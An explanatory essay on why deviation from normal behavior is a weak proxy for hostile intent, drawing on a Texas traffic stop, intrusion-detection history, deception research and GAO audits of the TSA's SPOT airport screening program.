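# Why deviation from normal behavior is a poor proxy for hostile intent in AI threat detection

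## What behavior-based threat detection does and what it assumes

Behavior-based threat detection uses observed behavior to look for people, programs or AI systems that mean harm. Many such systems model normal conduct in a given setting, measure how far each new observation departs from it, and treat a large departure as grounds for suspicion. Border agencies apply the method to vehicles, airport officers to passengers, and companies to the staff and computers on their networks. It is now also used to monitor AI agents. The method is attractive because nobody has to describe the attack in advance. However, it measures only how unusual conduct is, which is different from whether its purpose is hostile.

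A traffic stop in Texas illustrates the difficulty. On March 16, 2022, Alek Schott, who sells equipment to pipeline companies, was driving home to Houston after visiting a customer near Carrizo Springs, in South Texas. According to court records cited in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), federal agents knew that he had driven down from Houston, slept in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a female colleague there in the morning and gone with her to a business meeting. The Border Patrol, the federal agency that polices the land borders, asked Bexar County sheriff's deputies to stop him. Deputy Joel Babb did, saying Schott had drifted out of his lane, but Schott's dashboard camera recorded no drifting. According to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*,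 an account by Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, Babb told Schott that he does "behavioral analysis" and later gave Schott's nervousness as the reason for the drug dog. Three officers searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing.

A federal jury found the county liable on September 28, 2026. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centered on the traffic violation that never happened and on a county policy or custom behind the stop. The legal fault therefore lay in the stop, but Schott had come under suspicion earlier, when a person or a system inferred from an unusual trip that the driver might be a smuggler. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) attributes the original flag to AI-powered license plate readers, while Tau and Burke describe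 agents who observed the trip. The inference is the same in both accounts, and it raises the question of when an unusual trip justifies suspicion of smuggling.

### From observation to action

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps, whether they monitor trucks or laptops. The first step is deciding what to record. Roadside cameras photograph license plates, and software converts each picture into text with a location attached. On an office computer, the data may come from the activity log built into Windows. Berlin, Slater and Saxe (2015), in *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs*, collected about 300,000 to 600,000 logged events per computer per day, even after excluding every event in which a program only read a file.

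The next element is the baseline, a record or model of normal behavior in that setting. The Border Patrol analyzes stored plate scans to identify what it calls "patterns of life". An experienced officer's sense of how drivers usually behave is also a baseline, even though it isn't statistical. A former official told Tau and Burke that the plate program was a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to form in the field.

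The system then gives each new observation *x* a score, *s*(*x*), for how far it departs from the baseline. If *s*(*x*) is greater than a chosen threshold, *t*, the observation is an anomaly. Such a system is called an anomaly detector, and its builders usually give it no examples of real threats. For an employee who nearly always logs in between 8 and 10 a.m., a login at 3 a.m. gets a high score and one at 10:30 a.m. gets a low score. Whether a login at 6:30 a.m. sets off an alert depends on *t*, which the operator has to choose because the employee's behavior doesn't determine it. A lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless logins, so the operator has to weigh the risk of missing a threat against the time available for checking alerts. In the Border Patrol's case, Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

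An alert then goes to a person who investigates it or passes it on, and someone acts on it. A deputy might stop a truck, or an administrator might lock an account. The alert's meaning can change as people pass it along. The score measured how unusual a trip was, but the deputy who is asked to stop the truck takes the request as a warning about the driver, and may then find an ordinary answer or a nervous manner suspicious.

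### Counting right and wrong alerts

Each case the system evaluates either is a real threat or is not, and the system either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Real threat | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Miss | Correct pass |

Schott was a false alarm. The standard measures of a detector are all ratios between these cells:

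- Base rate, the share of real threats among everything screened: (hits + misses) ÷ all cases.
- Detection rate, the share of real threats that the detector flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
- False positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

Vendors and researchers tend to quote the detection rate and the false positive rate, both of which start from cases already known to be threats or harmless. The deputy at the roadside has only the flag, so he needs the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. When threats are rare, precision can be very low even if the other two figures look excellent. Babb gave a rough estimate of something close to it when he told Schott after the search that "nine times out of 10, this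 is what happens". Schott's lawyers take this to mean that the department's searches usually turn up nothing. If so, about one search in ten found something, but Babb's figure was an offhand remark rather than a count, and it covers searches in general, not specifically those that began with a travel pattern.

Misses are even harder to count, because nobody searches the trucks that drive past. Agencies that want to show results are therefore tempted to use a surrogate outcome, which means counting something easy, such as arrests of any kind, instead of what matters, such as stopped attacks.

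### The chain of assumptions

Hostile intent is a purpose to cause harm or defeat security; documents of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, call it "mal-intent". No camera or log records a purpose. Deviation from the baseline serves as a proxy for it, that is, as something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Whether the proxy is any good is a question of validity, the question whether an indicator or score measures what it is said to measure. For deviation to be a valid measure of hostile intent, the following would all have to be true, at least roughly:

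1. Hostile actors behave differently from harmless ones.
2. The difference shows in what the system records.
3. Few harmless actors differ from the baseline in the same way.
4. The baseline is right for everyone to whom the operator applies it.
5. Hostile actors cannot hide the difference, or do not try.

A behavior-based detector misses hostile actors who behave like everybody else, differ only in ways nobody records, or hide the evidence. It produces false alarms when harmless people do unusual things or when the baseline describes some people better than others. A system can make both kinds of error at once, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other.

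The assumption that hostile actors behave differently is most plausible when a system can observe the hostile act itself. For example, few programs encrypt every file on a disk, so one that does stands out. The assumption is much harder to support for a person who has a hostile plan but has not yet acted on it.

Even a real difference in behavior may go unrecorded. Berlin and colleagues dropped file reads from their logs because nearly all malicious behavior changes something on the machine. They name reconnaissance, in which an intruder only looks around, as a notable exception. Their choice was sensible because a full log quickly overwhelms ordinary storage, but a program could then read many files and leave little trace.

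In a company of any size, somebody does something harmless every day that deviates from normal behavior. Berlin and colleagues note that a log can depart from expectation when an employee installs new software, moves to another job in the company, or lets a colleague use the computer for an afternoon. They add that false alarms can make administrators lose trust in a detector they are supposed to act on.

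The assumption about the baseline is less obvious, and Schott's case depends on it. He regularly drives from Houston to the oil fields of south Texas for work. A night in Carrizo Springs is unremarkable compared with his own past trips or those of other people who supply the oil industry, but compared with general traffic it looks like a quick trip to the border region and back. The right comparison depends on who the driver is, which the plate reader does not record.

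A baseline that fits one group worse than another may cause disparate impact, in which a rule that names no group burdens one group more than others. Tau and Burke describe another Texas stop that the Border Patrol requested, in which a police officer arrested Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers in Latino communities who are used to paying in cash. Prosecutors never charged him. Carrying that much cash is rare among drivers in general, but if the supervisor is right, it was a normal part of Gutierrez Lugo's job.

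The evidence is mixed on how easily threats can hide from behavior-based detection. Berlin and colleagues note that some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspect programs, and holds back its malicious behavior if so. They also argue that behavior is harder to disguise than the program file, since malware has to do its damage eventually. The Border Patrol's parent agency opposed the release of records in Texas, arguing that they would help people "avoid detection". The agency may well be right, but its argument implies that at least some of the people the program is meant to catch could behave differently if they knew how it worked.

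### Two origins

The idea reached computer security first. *A Historical Perspective*, a chapter on the history of intrusion detection, starts its timeline in 1980. That year, James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its use, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype, the Intrusion Detection Expert System. Dorothy Denning supplied the general theory in "An Intrusion-Detection Model", which she presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987. She hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a computer system requires using the system abnormally, so a monitor with a record of normal use could find break-ins among the abnormal patterns. For instance, someone guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins.

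Denning's hypothesis is that misuse involves abnormal use. If it is true, abnormal events are a sensible place to look for intruders. Concluding that an abnormal event is probably an intrusion also requires assuming that few harmless users deviate from normal behavior, which the hypothesis does not include. Similarly, even if every burglar wears gloves, it does not follow that a person in gloves is probably a burglar, since many other people may wear them too.

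In *ToLeRating UR-STD*, Feyereisl and Aickelin (2010) report that the security researchers Gates and Taylor had pointed out disparities between Denning's paper and the way many later researchers use her model. Feyereisl and Aickelin base their own design on the premise that anomalous behavior is not in itself malicious. It also checks whether a program makes any of 23 requests to the operating system that attackers use to gain full control, and raises the level of suspicion if the program never made that request during training. They built only a proof of concept and left the effect of the extra check to further testing, so the paper is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the check solves it.

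The other line of behavior-based threat detection is airport screening. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the TSA later trained officers to watch passengers for behavioral indicators, which are listed signs, such as fidgeting or an unusual route, that the observer takes as evidence of hostile intent. Denning's readers were drawing the same inference about computer accounts, but with more information about each one. An account may have months of its own history as a baseline, while an officer at a checkpoint sees a stranger for a few minutes and has to compare that stranger with other people.

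### Why not simply look for known attacks?

The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature detection, which matches activity against descriptions of known attacks or forbidden acts and needs no baseline of normal behavior. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, treats the two as separate methods, but one system can use both. SRI's prototype already combined statistical scoring with fixed rules.

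Antivirus software is the familiar example of signature matching. Berlin and colleagues write that a well-made signature detector can catch 90% or more of common malware with virtually no false positives. On their own collection of 14,679 malicious programs, three commercial antivirus products caught 88%, 90% and 95%. They thought these figures probably overstated the products' performance, partly because much of the malware was more than two years old and the vendors had had time to catalog it. A signature describes one particular thing, so an attacker who makes a small change to the source code, or compiles it differently, may have a program that no longer matches.

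The case for anomaly detection is strongest for new attacks, because nobody can write a signature for an attack that nobody has seen. Examples of normal behavior, however, are plentiful and easy to collect on any working network. An anomaly detector needs only these examples, and because it separates normal behavior from everything else, it can recognize a new attack, as Rastogi (2019) points out in *Exploring Information Centrality for Intrusion Detection in Large Networks*.

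The argument is good, but it often proves less than its users need. It shows that signatures will miss a new attack until someone describes it, but not that the attack will look unusual in the data the system happens to record. It also has no bearing on how many of the resulting alerts will be attacks. Rastogi, who favors anomaly detection, warns that anyone who treats a network as a black box and expects the tool to work at once will get very many false positives.

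Behavior-based detectors can also learn from examples of both malicious and harmless behavior, rather than only matching known attacks or flagging unusual activity. Berlin and colleagues took this approach because they worried about the false alarms that active users would cause. Their detector caught 83% of malware samples at a false positive rate of 0.1%, including 78% of the samples that the antivirus products had missed. The test was modest, since the malware ran in a sandbox and only four office computers supplied logs of real daily use. The detector's score rose when behavior resembled that of malware, so an employee's behavior would not, in principle, trigger it merely by being unusual.

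## Whether hostile intent shows in how people act

Malware has to do its damage eventually, so a detector can watch for the damage. But a person who plans to attack an airplane may behave like every other passenger in the security line. Screening people by their behavior therefore depends on the psychological theory that the plan will show in a person's face, voice or movements before he acts on it.

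The TSA's airport program relied on this theory. Its behavior detection officers looked for signs of "stress, fear, or deception" and sent passengers who met certain criteria to extra screening, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

### The leakage theory

The reasoning behind behavioral indicators has three steps. First, someone hiding a hostile plan feels afraid or guilty, or has to think harder than an honest person to keep his story straight. Second, he can't fully hide that strain, so he fidgets, looks away or speaks in a higher voice. Third, an observer notices these signs and correctly attributes them to the plan.

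Psychologists use the term "leakage" for hidden feelings showing in behavior. Darwin believed in 1872 that people would find it difficult to suppress a strong emotion on purpose (Hartwig and Bond, 2014, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*). In 1969, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed a modern version of the idea. They argued that people control their faces best, because others watch and react to faces, and their legs and feet worst, so deception should show most in the legs and feet. Ekman and Mark Frank later argued that high stakes produce the emotions that give a liar away. By 2001, however, Ekman was emphasizing how ambiguous these signs are and how easily an observer misreads another person's quirks, according to Bond and DePaulo (2006) in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*.

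Hostile intent may not cause strain as reliably as it seems. Bond and DePaulo think the tormented liar is largely a stereotype that people apply to others, while seeing their own lies as practical and easy to excuse. They argue that high stakes tend to make a lie easier to justify. If they are right, an attacker who is convinced of his cause may feel little guilt about hiding his intent, though he could still fear getting caught.

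Even when strain shows, it can have many causes other than hostile intent. A passenger may sweat because she has a fever or ran to the gate. Fear of flying can make a person's hands shake, and someone who has had bad experiences with the police may stiffen when an officer approaches. When an armed officer questions them at the roadside, many innocent drivers are as nervous as Alek Schott was. An observer sees the sweat or the shaking and has to guess the cause.

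How much a sign reveals depends on how much more common it is among people with hostile intent than among everyone else. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | hostile) ÷ P(sign | harmless)

Suppose 60% of attackers fidget in line and 50% of other passengers do. Seeing a passenger fidget then multiplies the odds that he is an attacker by 1.2, the ratio of the two rates. If 60% of the other passengers fidget too, the ratio is 1 and fidgeting doesn't change the odds, even though most attackers do it. Real figures for attackers are hard to get because there are so few attackers to observe. Psychologists have spent decades studying lying instead.

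### What liars do differently

In a typical deception experiment, researchers tell participants, often college students, either to lie or to tell the truth about an opinion or something they saw. The researchers then review recordings of the participants for behaviors, called cues, that might differ between the two groups. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined the results of 120 such studies, covering 158 cues. Most of the cues had no relation to lying, and those that did were generally weak.

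Familiar signs of nervousness were poor indicators of lying. According to the summary of the results in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), looking away was not a valid sign of lying, and fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words had no systematic link to it. Liars did have wider pupils and higher voices, which suggests some tension. They also spoke for less time, gave fewer details and told less plausible stories. The correlation between lying and the number of details was −0.20, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect negative one.

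People's beliefs about the signs of lying are quite different from the research findings. In a survey of 58 countries, respondents in 51 of them named gaze more often than any other sign. The cues with some research support are often in what a person says, such as the number of details in a story. An officer watching a line from across the room cannot assess those cues because he has not heard anyone's account.

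Even the modest effects in the published research may be too large. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, combined data from deception studies with computer simulations and concluded that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. In an experiment with 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, the groups must differ on a cue by about 0.64 standard deviations for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true difference is 0.1, a study this small reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the difference at least sixfold. If journals mainly publish significant results, a reader who averages them will think the cue is strong.

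The deception researcher Timothy Levine argues on his website that researchers in this area often fit a model too closely to one set of data and seldom check it on another. He accepts that liars give fewer details on average, and considers this probably the best documented cue, but he calls the promise that cues will make people better lie detectors "false advertising".

### How well people judge

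Weak cues might still help a skilled observer who takes in the whole person. Bond and DePaulo tested this by pooling 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

Those figures amount to a detection rate of 47% for lies and a false positive rate of 39%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, the same as for the invented fidgeters. Bond and DePaulo point out that an effect of this size is not trivial by the standards of social psychology, where more than half of studied effects are smaller. That is a fair defense of the research, but a ratio of 1.2 is still weak grounds for picking out a passenger.

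The figure for silent video is more relevant to a checkpoint. When judges could see a person but not hear them, their accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. With sound it was 53% to 54%. Contrary to Ekman and Friesen's prediction about the body, judges did no better when they saw only the body than when they saw only the face, though Bond and DePaulo caution that too few studies had tested the body alone to settle the matter.

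In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no better than ordinary people at judging which of the same statements were lies. Across the whole literature, professionals were somewhat less inclined to believe people, so they would suspect more liars but also more honest people.

Judges who had already seen a person before judging them were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who had not. Comparing people with their own baseline behavior therefore seems to help slightly, but the officer at the checkpoint usually hasn't seen the person before.

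There are two obvious explanations for such poor judgment. People may look for the wrong signs, in which case training could help them, or there may be too little to see. Hartwig and Bond's 2011 paper separated the two with a lens model, which treats a judgment as something that passes through the visible cues as light passes through a lens. They expressed accuracy as a correlation between what people judged and what was true, and split it into three factors:

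0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well behavior predicts lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same kind of behavior predicts the judges' verdicts, which is roughly how consistently the judges use it. The 0.93 measures how closely the two predictions agree, and it is high because people mostly respond to the right cues, regardless of which cues they name in surveys. If the judges had been perfectly consistent and weighed every cue correctly, the last two factors would both be 1, and the accuracy would still be only 0.36.

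The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond inferred it from the other numbers by assuming that certain errors were unrelated. A different assumption lowers it to between 0.73 and 0.86, though behavior is still the weakest factor. In other fields where psychologists have used the model, cues predicted what people were judging with an average correlation of 0.80. Teaching officers a better list of signs can't help them much, because the behavior they see contains so little information about lying.

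### Combined cues and high stakes

The best evidence in favor of reading behavior comes from a 2014 paper by the same two researchers, Hartwig and Bond, who tested how well statistical formulas could separate lies from truths using several cues at once. Across 144 samples with more than 9,000 liars and truth-tellers, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with actual lying. Researchers had fitted each formula to answers they already knew, so Hartwig and Bond also estimated how it would do on new statements, and the correlation fell to 0.42. That corresponds to about 68% correct, far better than the 54% that people achieve.

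So lying does leave a trace in behavior, and people fail to use all of it. If the formula's errors fell evenly on liars and honest people, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.1. But Hartwig and Bond note that the method works only where many people have told lies and truths in similar situations and the researchers know which were which, so the result does not show that a checklist would work for an officer. On average, nearly half of the cues in a study concerned the content of speech, and only a fifth were visible. The visible cues may still have been useful, since studies with a larger share of them did not do significantly worse. But the cues came from people who were making statements, often in interviews, and a passenger in line may not be making one.

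Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, argue that people struggle to combine many supposed cues and do better if they rely only on the best one, which in their work was how detailed a statement is. This is some evidence against the view that human lie detection is hopeless, but it supports paying attention to what people say rather than to their body language.

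Defenders of behavioral screening also argue that the stakes in the experiments are too low. A student who lies about an opinion for course credit risks nothing, while an attacker risks prison or death and should therefore give away much more. Hartwig and Bond tested this argument with the available studies. Sixteen of their samples involved highly motivated liars, most of whom were covering up a real crime. The correlation was 0.55 for highly motivated liars, 0.48 for moderately motivated liars and 0.54 for people with no special motive, and the differences were not statistically significant. Lies that came with strong emotion were no easier to detect than others.

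One likely explanation is that high stakes affect honest people too. An innocent suspect in a police interview has as much to lose as a guilty one, and may be just as tense. Bond and DePaulo's numbers fit this explanation. Judges who watched silent video believed 54% of the people who had little reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of those with a strong reason. People who badly wanted to be believed looked more dishonest, whether or not they were lying. Nearly everyone at an airport checkpoint has a reason to want an officer's trust.

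There is still some support for the objection about stakes. In 20 studies where researchers varied how motivated people were, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when people were more motivated, although this advantage disappeared in comparisons between studies. Serious lies may also produce different cues from trivial ones, not just stronger versions of the same cues. Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist who has worked on this idea, studied public appeals in cases where the person appealing might be the murderer. She and her colleagues found that a combination of facial expressions and wording, including a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language, predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reported in 2025 that the same signs did not work when she tried them on new cases. The original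 90% may have depended largely on the particular cases in the first sample.

No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real attack, so nobody can rule out that attackers unintentionally reveal more through their behavior than other liars do. But that possibility is not evidence that they do, so an agency that relies on it is assuming what it needs to show.

### Lying about the past and planning for the future

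Everything so far concerns lying, which is different from hostile intent. Hartwig and Bond define deception as an attempt to make another person believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A passenger who plans an attack may not have to do this. If an officer asks where he is flying, he can truthfully say "Denver." Many people with no hostile intent lie to officers, for instance to hide an affair, an embarrassing medical condition or undeclared liquor. A perfect lie detector would therefore miss some attackers and flag many people who are no danger to an airplane.

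The lies in these studies are also mostly about past events or current opinions rather than future plans. Even in the high-stakes samples, people were covering up crimes or, in a few cases, making false allegations of sexual abuse. They had something specific to conceal and had to invent a version of it that fit the facts. A plan exists only in the planner's head, and he may still abandon it. He doesn't have to invent a false memory to hide it. He can also prepare his answers, and in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges found prepared lies harder to tell from truths than unprepared ones.

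Hostile intent is also much harder to study than lying. A researcher who assigns people to lie knows who lied. To learn whether fidgeting predicts attacks, a researcher would have to observe many travelers and then find out which of them had been planning an attack, including those who changed their minds, but that information hardly ever exists.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense, reviewed the subject in 2008 and found very little research that dealt with intent. It also objected to the common practice of counting arrests of drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success, because these arrests don't show that a program can pick out terrorists. They are weak evidence of that ability because the people arrested have an immediate reason to fear the officer. A smuggler is carrying drugs, and a person with a warrant knows that an identity check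 could lead to jail that afternoon. An attacker with valid papers and nothing illegal in his bag, perhaps on a trip to study the checkpoint, may have no such reason.

After an army major allegedly killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered whether targeted violence could be predicted. The board concluded that physiology and neuroscience offered no useful way to do so, according to FAS's *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says*, and recommended concentrating on preventing violence and limiting the harm. An employer or commander may know a person for years, unlike a checkpoint screener, but that did not make the prediction problem easier.

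Davis, Perry and colleagues (2013) reviewed the science for the research organization RAND in *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts*, and focused on what behavioral signs might add to other information. They wanted more work on methods for combining "fuzzy, imperfect, heterogeneous information", with computers processing the data and people supplying expertise and judgment. They also warned that security systems can frighten innocent people, insult them or deprive them of privacy. Their proposal to combine sources is sensible if each source carries some information about intent and the sources don't all go wrong for the same reason. For example, fear of flying can give a passenger a racing heart, a sweating face and a shaking voice, so all three measurements would mislead for the same reason.

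### Software as the observer

Software does not get tired or bored, it applies the same rule to everyone, and it can measure cues an officer would miss, such as a slight widening of the pupils or a small rise in pitch. In the lens model, a machine could raise the 0.63 that reflects the judges' inconsistency. It could raise the 0.36 only by finding cues that human coders had overlooked, which may be possible. Hartwig and Bond left machine learning out of their 2014 analysis, so their 68% is not an upper limit for software.

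Still, their data give some reason for caution. The studies used between 2 and 255 cues, and those that used more did not detect lies significantly better. The study with 255 cues analyzed more than 8,000 utterances from only 32 people. With so many measurements of so few people, a program can easily learn to treat the habits of those individuals as signs of lying. Ten Brinke's signs may have failed for a similar reason, and having a program read the faces would not fix that problem.

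The European Union tested the idea at its borders with iBorderCtrl, a research project it funded from 2016 to 2019. An animated border guard questioned travelers through a webcam while software scored their faces for signs of deception. The software was built to detect the same thing as the human studies, whether a person's answers were false. A traveler who answered truthfully about his luggage and destination would have given it no lie to detect, whatever he meant to do after he arrived.

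To train software on intent itself, a developer would need recordings of people about to commit attacks and of harmless people in the same setting. Recordings of people about to attack are extremely scarce. Volunteers can play attackers, but they know they face no consequences if they fail, and a program trained on them learns how volunteers act. The other option, an anomaly detector, can measure very precisely how far a traveler deviates from normal behavior, but it cannot tell a passenger hiding a weapon from one terrified of flying.

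## What auditors found when they tested the airport behavior checklist

The TSA had officers use a checklist to tell those two passengers apart. It began trials of the program, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), at New England airports in 2003 and 2004 and expanded it nationally from November 2006. By fiscal year 2012, about 3,000 behavior detection officers worked at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent roughly $900 million on the program since 2007, according to GAO. Officers had to log every passenger they pulled aside, so auditors could later compare the officers' suspicions with what the searches found.

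### How the points worked

Officers usually worked in pairs beside the checkpoint line. Their procedures listed 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, including some that concerned appearance, and gave each sign a number of points. A sign counted only if it stood out from the baseline, which here meant ordinary conditions at that checkpoint. If the hall is hot and everyone is sweating, for example, one more sweating passenger should score nothing. The score of a passenger *x* was a simple sum:

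*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉₄*x*₉₄

Each *x*ᵢ is 1 if the officer sees sign *i* and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the sign's point value. Officers memorized the signs and points during four days in a classroom and three on the job. They added the points in their heads while watching a moving line. The TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. Its staffing analysis assumed one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, which leaves eight seconds each if the officer looks at one person at a time. David Givens, a specialist in body language whose work the TSA cited to support its indicators, told GAO that most people would find it difficult to detect more than nine nonverbal signs, even with training.

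If a passenger's score passed a first threshold, the officers patted down the passenger, searched their bags and checked their documents, while making conversation to find out the reason for the behavior. Both officers had to agree that the score had passed the threshold, but they did not have to see the same signs. One officer could count a stare and a stiff posture while the other counted a heavy coat and a yawn. The officers kept adding points during the search, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if the score passed a second, higher threshold, or if they found a forged document or an illegal item.

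SPOT was in effect an anomaly detector run by people. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA, told GAO that SPOT screened for people whose behavior was "above a baseline; anomalous". The checklist also specified which anomalies were suspicious and how suspicious each one was.

The TSA traced the method to El Al, the Israeli airline. However, El Al officials told GAO that their officers don't use a list of behaviors with points or a numerical threshold. They interview every passenger, take as long as they need, and may consider nationality, ethnicity and religion. El Al was also much smaller than the largest US carriers, with 34 aircraft and about 3.6 million boardings in 2008, when Southwest Airlines alone carried about 102 million passengers. El Al's record with long interviews is therefore not evidence for a points system that officers apply at a glance.

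### A national program without a test

In May 2010, GAO reported that the TSA had deployed SPOT across the country before establishing that the program had a valid scientific basis. The New England trials were designed to test whether officers could run the program at a working airport, not whether it found dangerous people. The TSA replied that it had acted quickly because existing layers of security might miss some threats, and that nobody had rigorously validated any other large screening program of this kind. Urgency is a fair reason to start a program, but a weaker reason to expand it almost fifteenfold without validating it, as the TSA did between March 2007 and July 2009.

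Officials said they had used professional judgment to set the points and meant the scoring system to make the process more objective. The system made the arithmetic uniform, but the total still depended on how accurately the officer perceived each sign and how well its point value had been chosen. Paul Ekman, whose research on emotion the TSA had cited, reviewed the scoring system and watched the program in operation. He told GAO that it was unclear whether the signs and points could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research on the question. He also wanted to know how long an officer could watch a line before getting tired. Mark Frank, who had worked with Ekman on high-stakes lies, had seen SPOT at an airport but had not reviewed its scoring or training. Givens did not know which of his indicators the TSA had picked.

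The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had concluded in 2008 that the evidence linking behavior to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent. TSA and DHS officials objected that the council had overlooked recent unpublished studies by DHS, the military and the intelligence agencies. When GAO asked for contacts who could explain this research, DHS could not provide any.

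In March 2009 a senior DHS official told Congress that an initial validation, using SPOT's own records, had found that passengers who showed certain signs were more likely to carry prohibited items. GAO then examined the records and found that the database had no automatic checks for missing or impossible entries and that its arrest figures were inconsistent. The database accepted no more than eight behaviors and six signs of deception per passenger, so officers who had seen more had to leave some out. GAO concluded that the data could not show whether any sign, or combination of signs, predicted anything.

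The auditors suggested using checkpoint video of people later charged with terrorism offenses as more direct evidence. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the TSA studied the idea and reported in April 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the picture quality was too poor to study behavior. The TSA therefore had almost no way to learn how terrorists had behaved at its checkpoints.

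### The 2011 validation study

DHS hired a contractor in 2007 to test SPOT and published the results in April 2011. One part of the study examined whether individual signs predicted trouble, and the other examined whether SPOT as a whole did better than picking passengers at random.

There were far too few terrorists to use as the outcome in either part of the study, so it defined a high-risk passenger as one who had forged documents, had a serious prohibited or illegal item, or ended up under arrest. In a 2012 plan, TSA listed the link between these surrogate outcomes and real terrorists or "mal-intent" among the things it ought to establish, but noted that it did not expect to measure the link precisely. Even a flawless study of this design would have shown only that SPOT finds people with forged passports, drugs or outstanding warrants.

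DHS defended the program by comparing it with random selection. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT's rules and 71,589 chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. A DHS official gave Congress a figure of nine times.

In November 2013, GAO published a detailed critique of the comparison. The two groups differed in much more than how officers had chosen them:

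| | Chosen by SPOT | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched | 23,265 | 71,589 |
| Share searched from July to September 2010 | 33% | 61% |
| Points at the start of the search | At least the first threshold | None or very few |
| Reasons for arrest | Mostly warrants, drunkenness, suspected illegal entry and disorderly conduct | Only forged documents and serious prohibited or illegal items |

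The difference in timing arose because the study was running short of random passengers. It began with 24 airports in December 2009 and added one in March and another 18 in July. Random searches rose from 2,459 in June to 20,561 in August, while searches under SPOT rose only from 1,734 to 2,818. Summer travelers differ from winter travelers, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect the season, though nobody knows whether this made SPOT look better or worse.

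The difference in starting points helped SPOT, at least in the count of arrests. Suppose SPOT sends passengers to be searched at 10 points and officers call the police at 15 (the TSA keeps the real numbers secret). A passenger chosen by SPOT starts the search with at least 10 points, while one chosen at random may start with 0. Suppose they start with 10 and 0, behave identically during the search, and each collect 6 more points. The first now has 16, so the officers call the police, who run his name and find an old warrant, and the study records him as high-risk. The second has 6, so he walks to his gate and the study records him as harmless, even if he has an identical warrant.

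The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. A search can reveal drugs or a forged passport in either group, but a warrant is usually discovered only when a police officer checks a name. GAO concluded that the arrest result might be considerably inflated, and suggested that the study could have used the same rule for both groups, with police called only when a search found a serious illegal item. GAO described SPOT's advantage on outcomes other than arrest as slight, although this is hard to reconcile with the study's results, in which the lowest multiple was four.

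The officers also knew whether each passenger had been selected at random or for their behavior. If they expected to find little on a randomly selected passenger, they may have searched less thoroughly and found less. The contractor recognized this risk and trained officers to treat everyone alike, but said it could not fully control the selections because the officers were doing their regular SPOT work at the same time. One of the outside experts who reviewed the study suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others search them.

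Random selection did not always work as planned. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and searched the seventh passenger. Local officials at several airports excluded types of passengers they considered unreasonable to search, and GAO notes that these passengers were potentially lower-risk. Excluding them would have made the random group look riskier than travelers in general, and so would have understated SPOT's advantage. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check procedures, nine of them in the last two months, when it was too late to correct much.

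The TSA used 43 airports whose local officials chose to take part, rather than a random sample. The contractor had proposed drawing from a list of 143. The TSA also let managers decide which checkpoints would search random passengers and when. The results therefore apply, at best, to those 43 airports.

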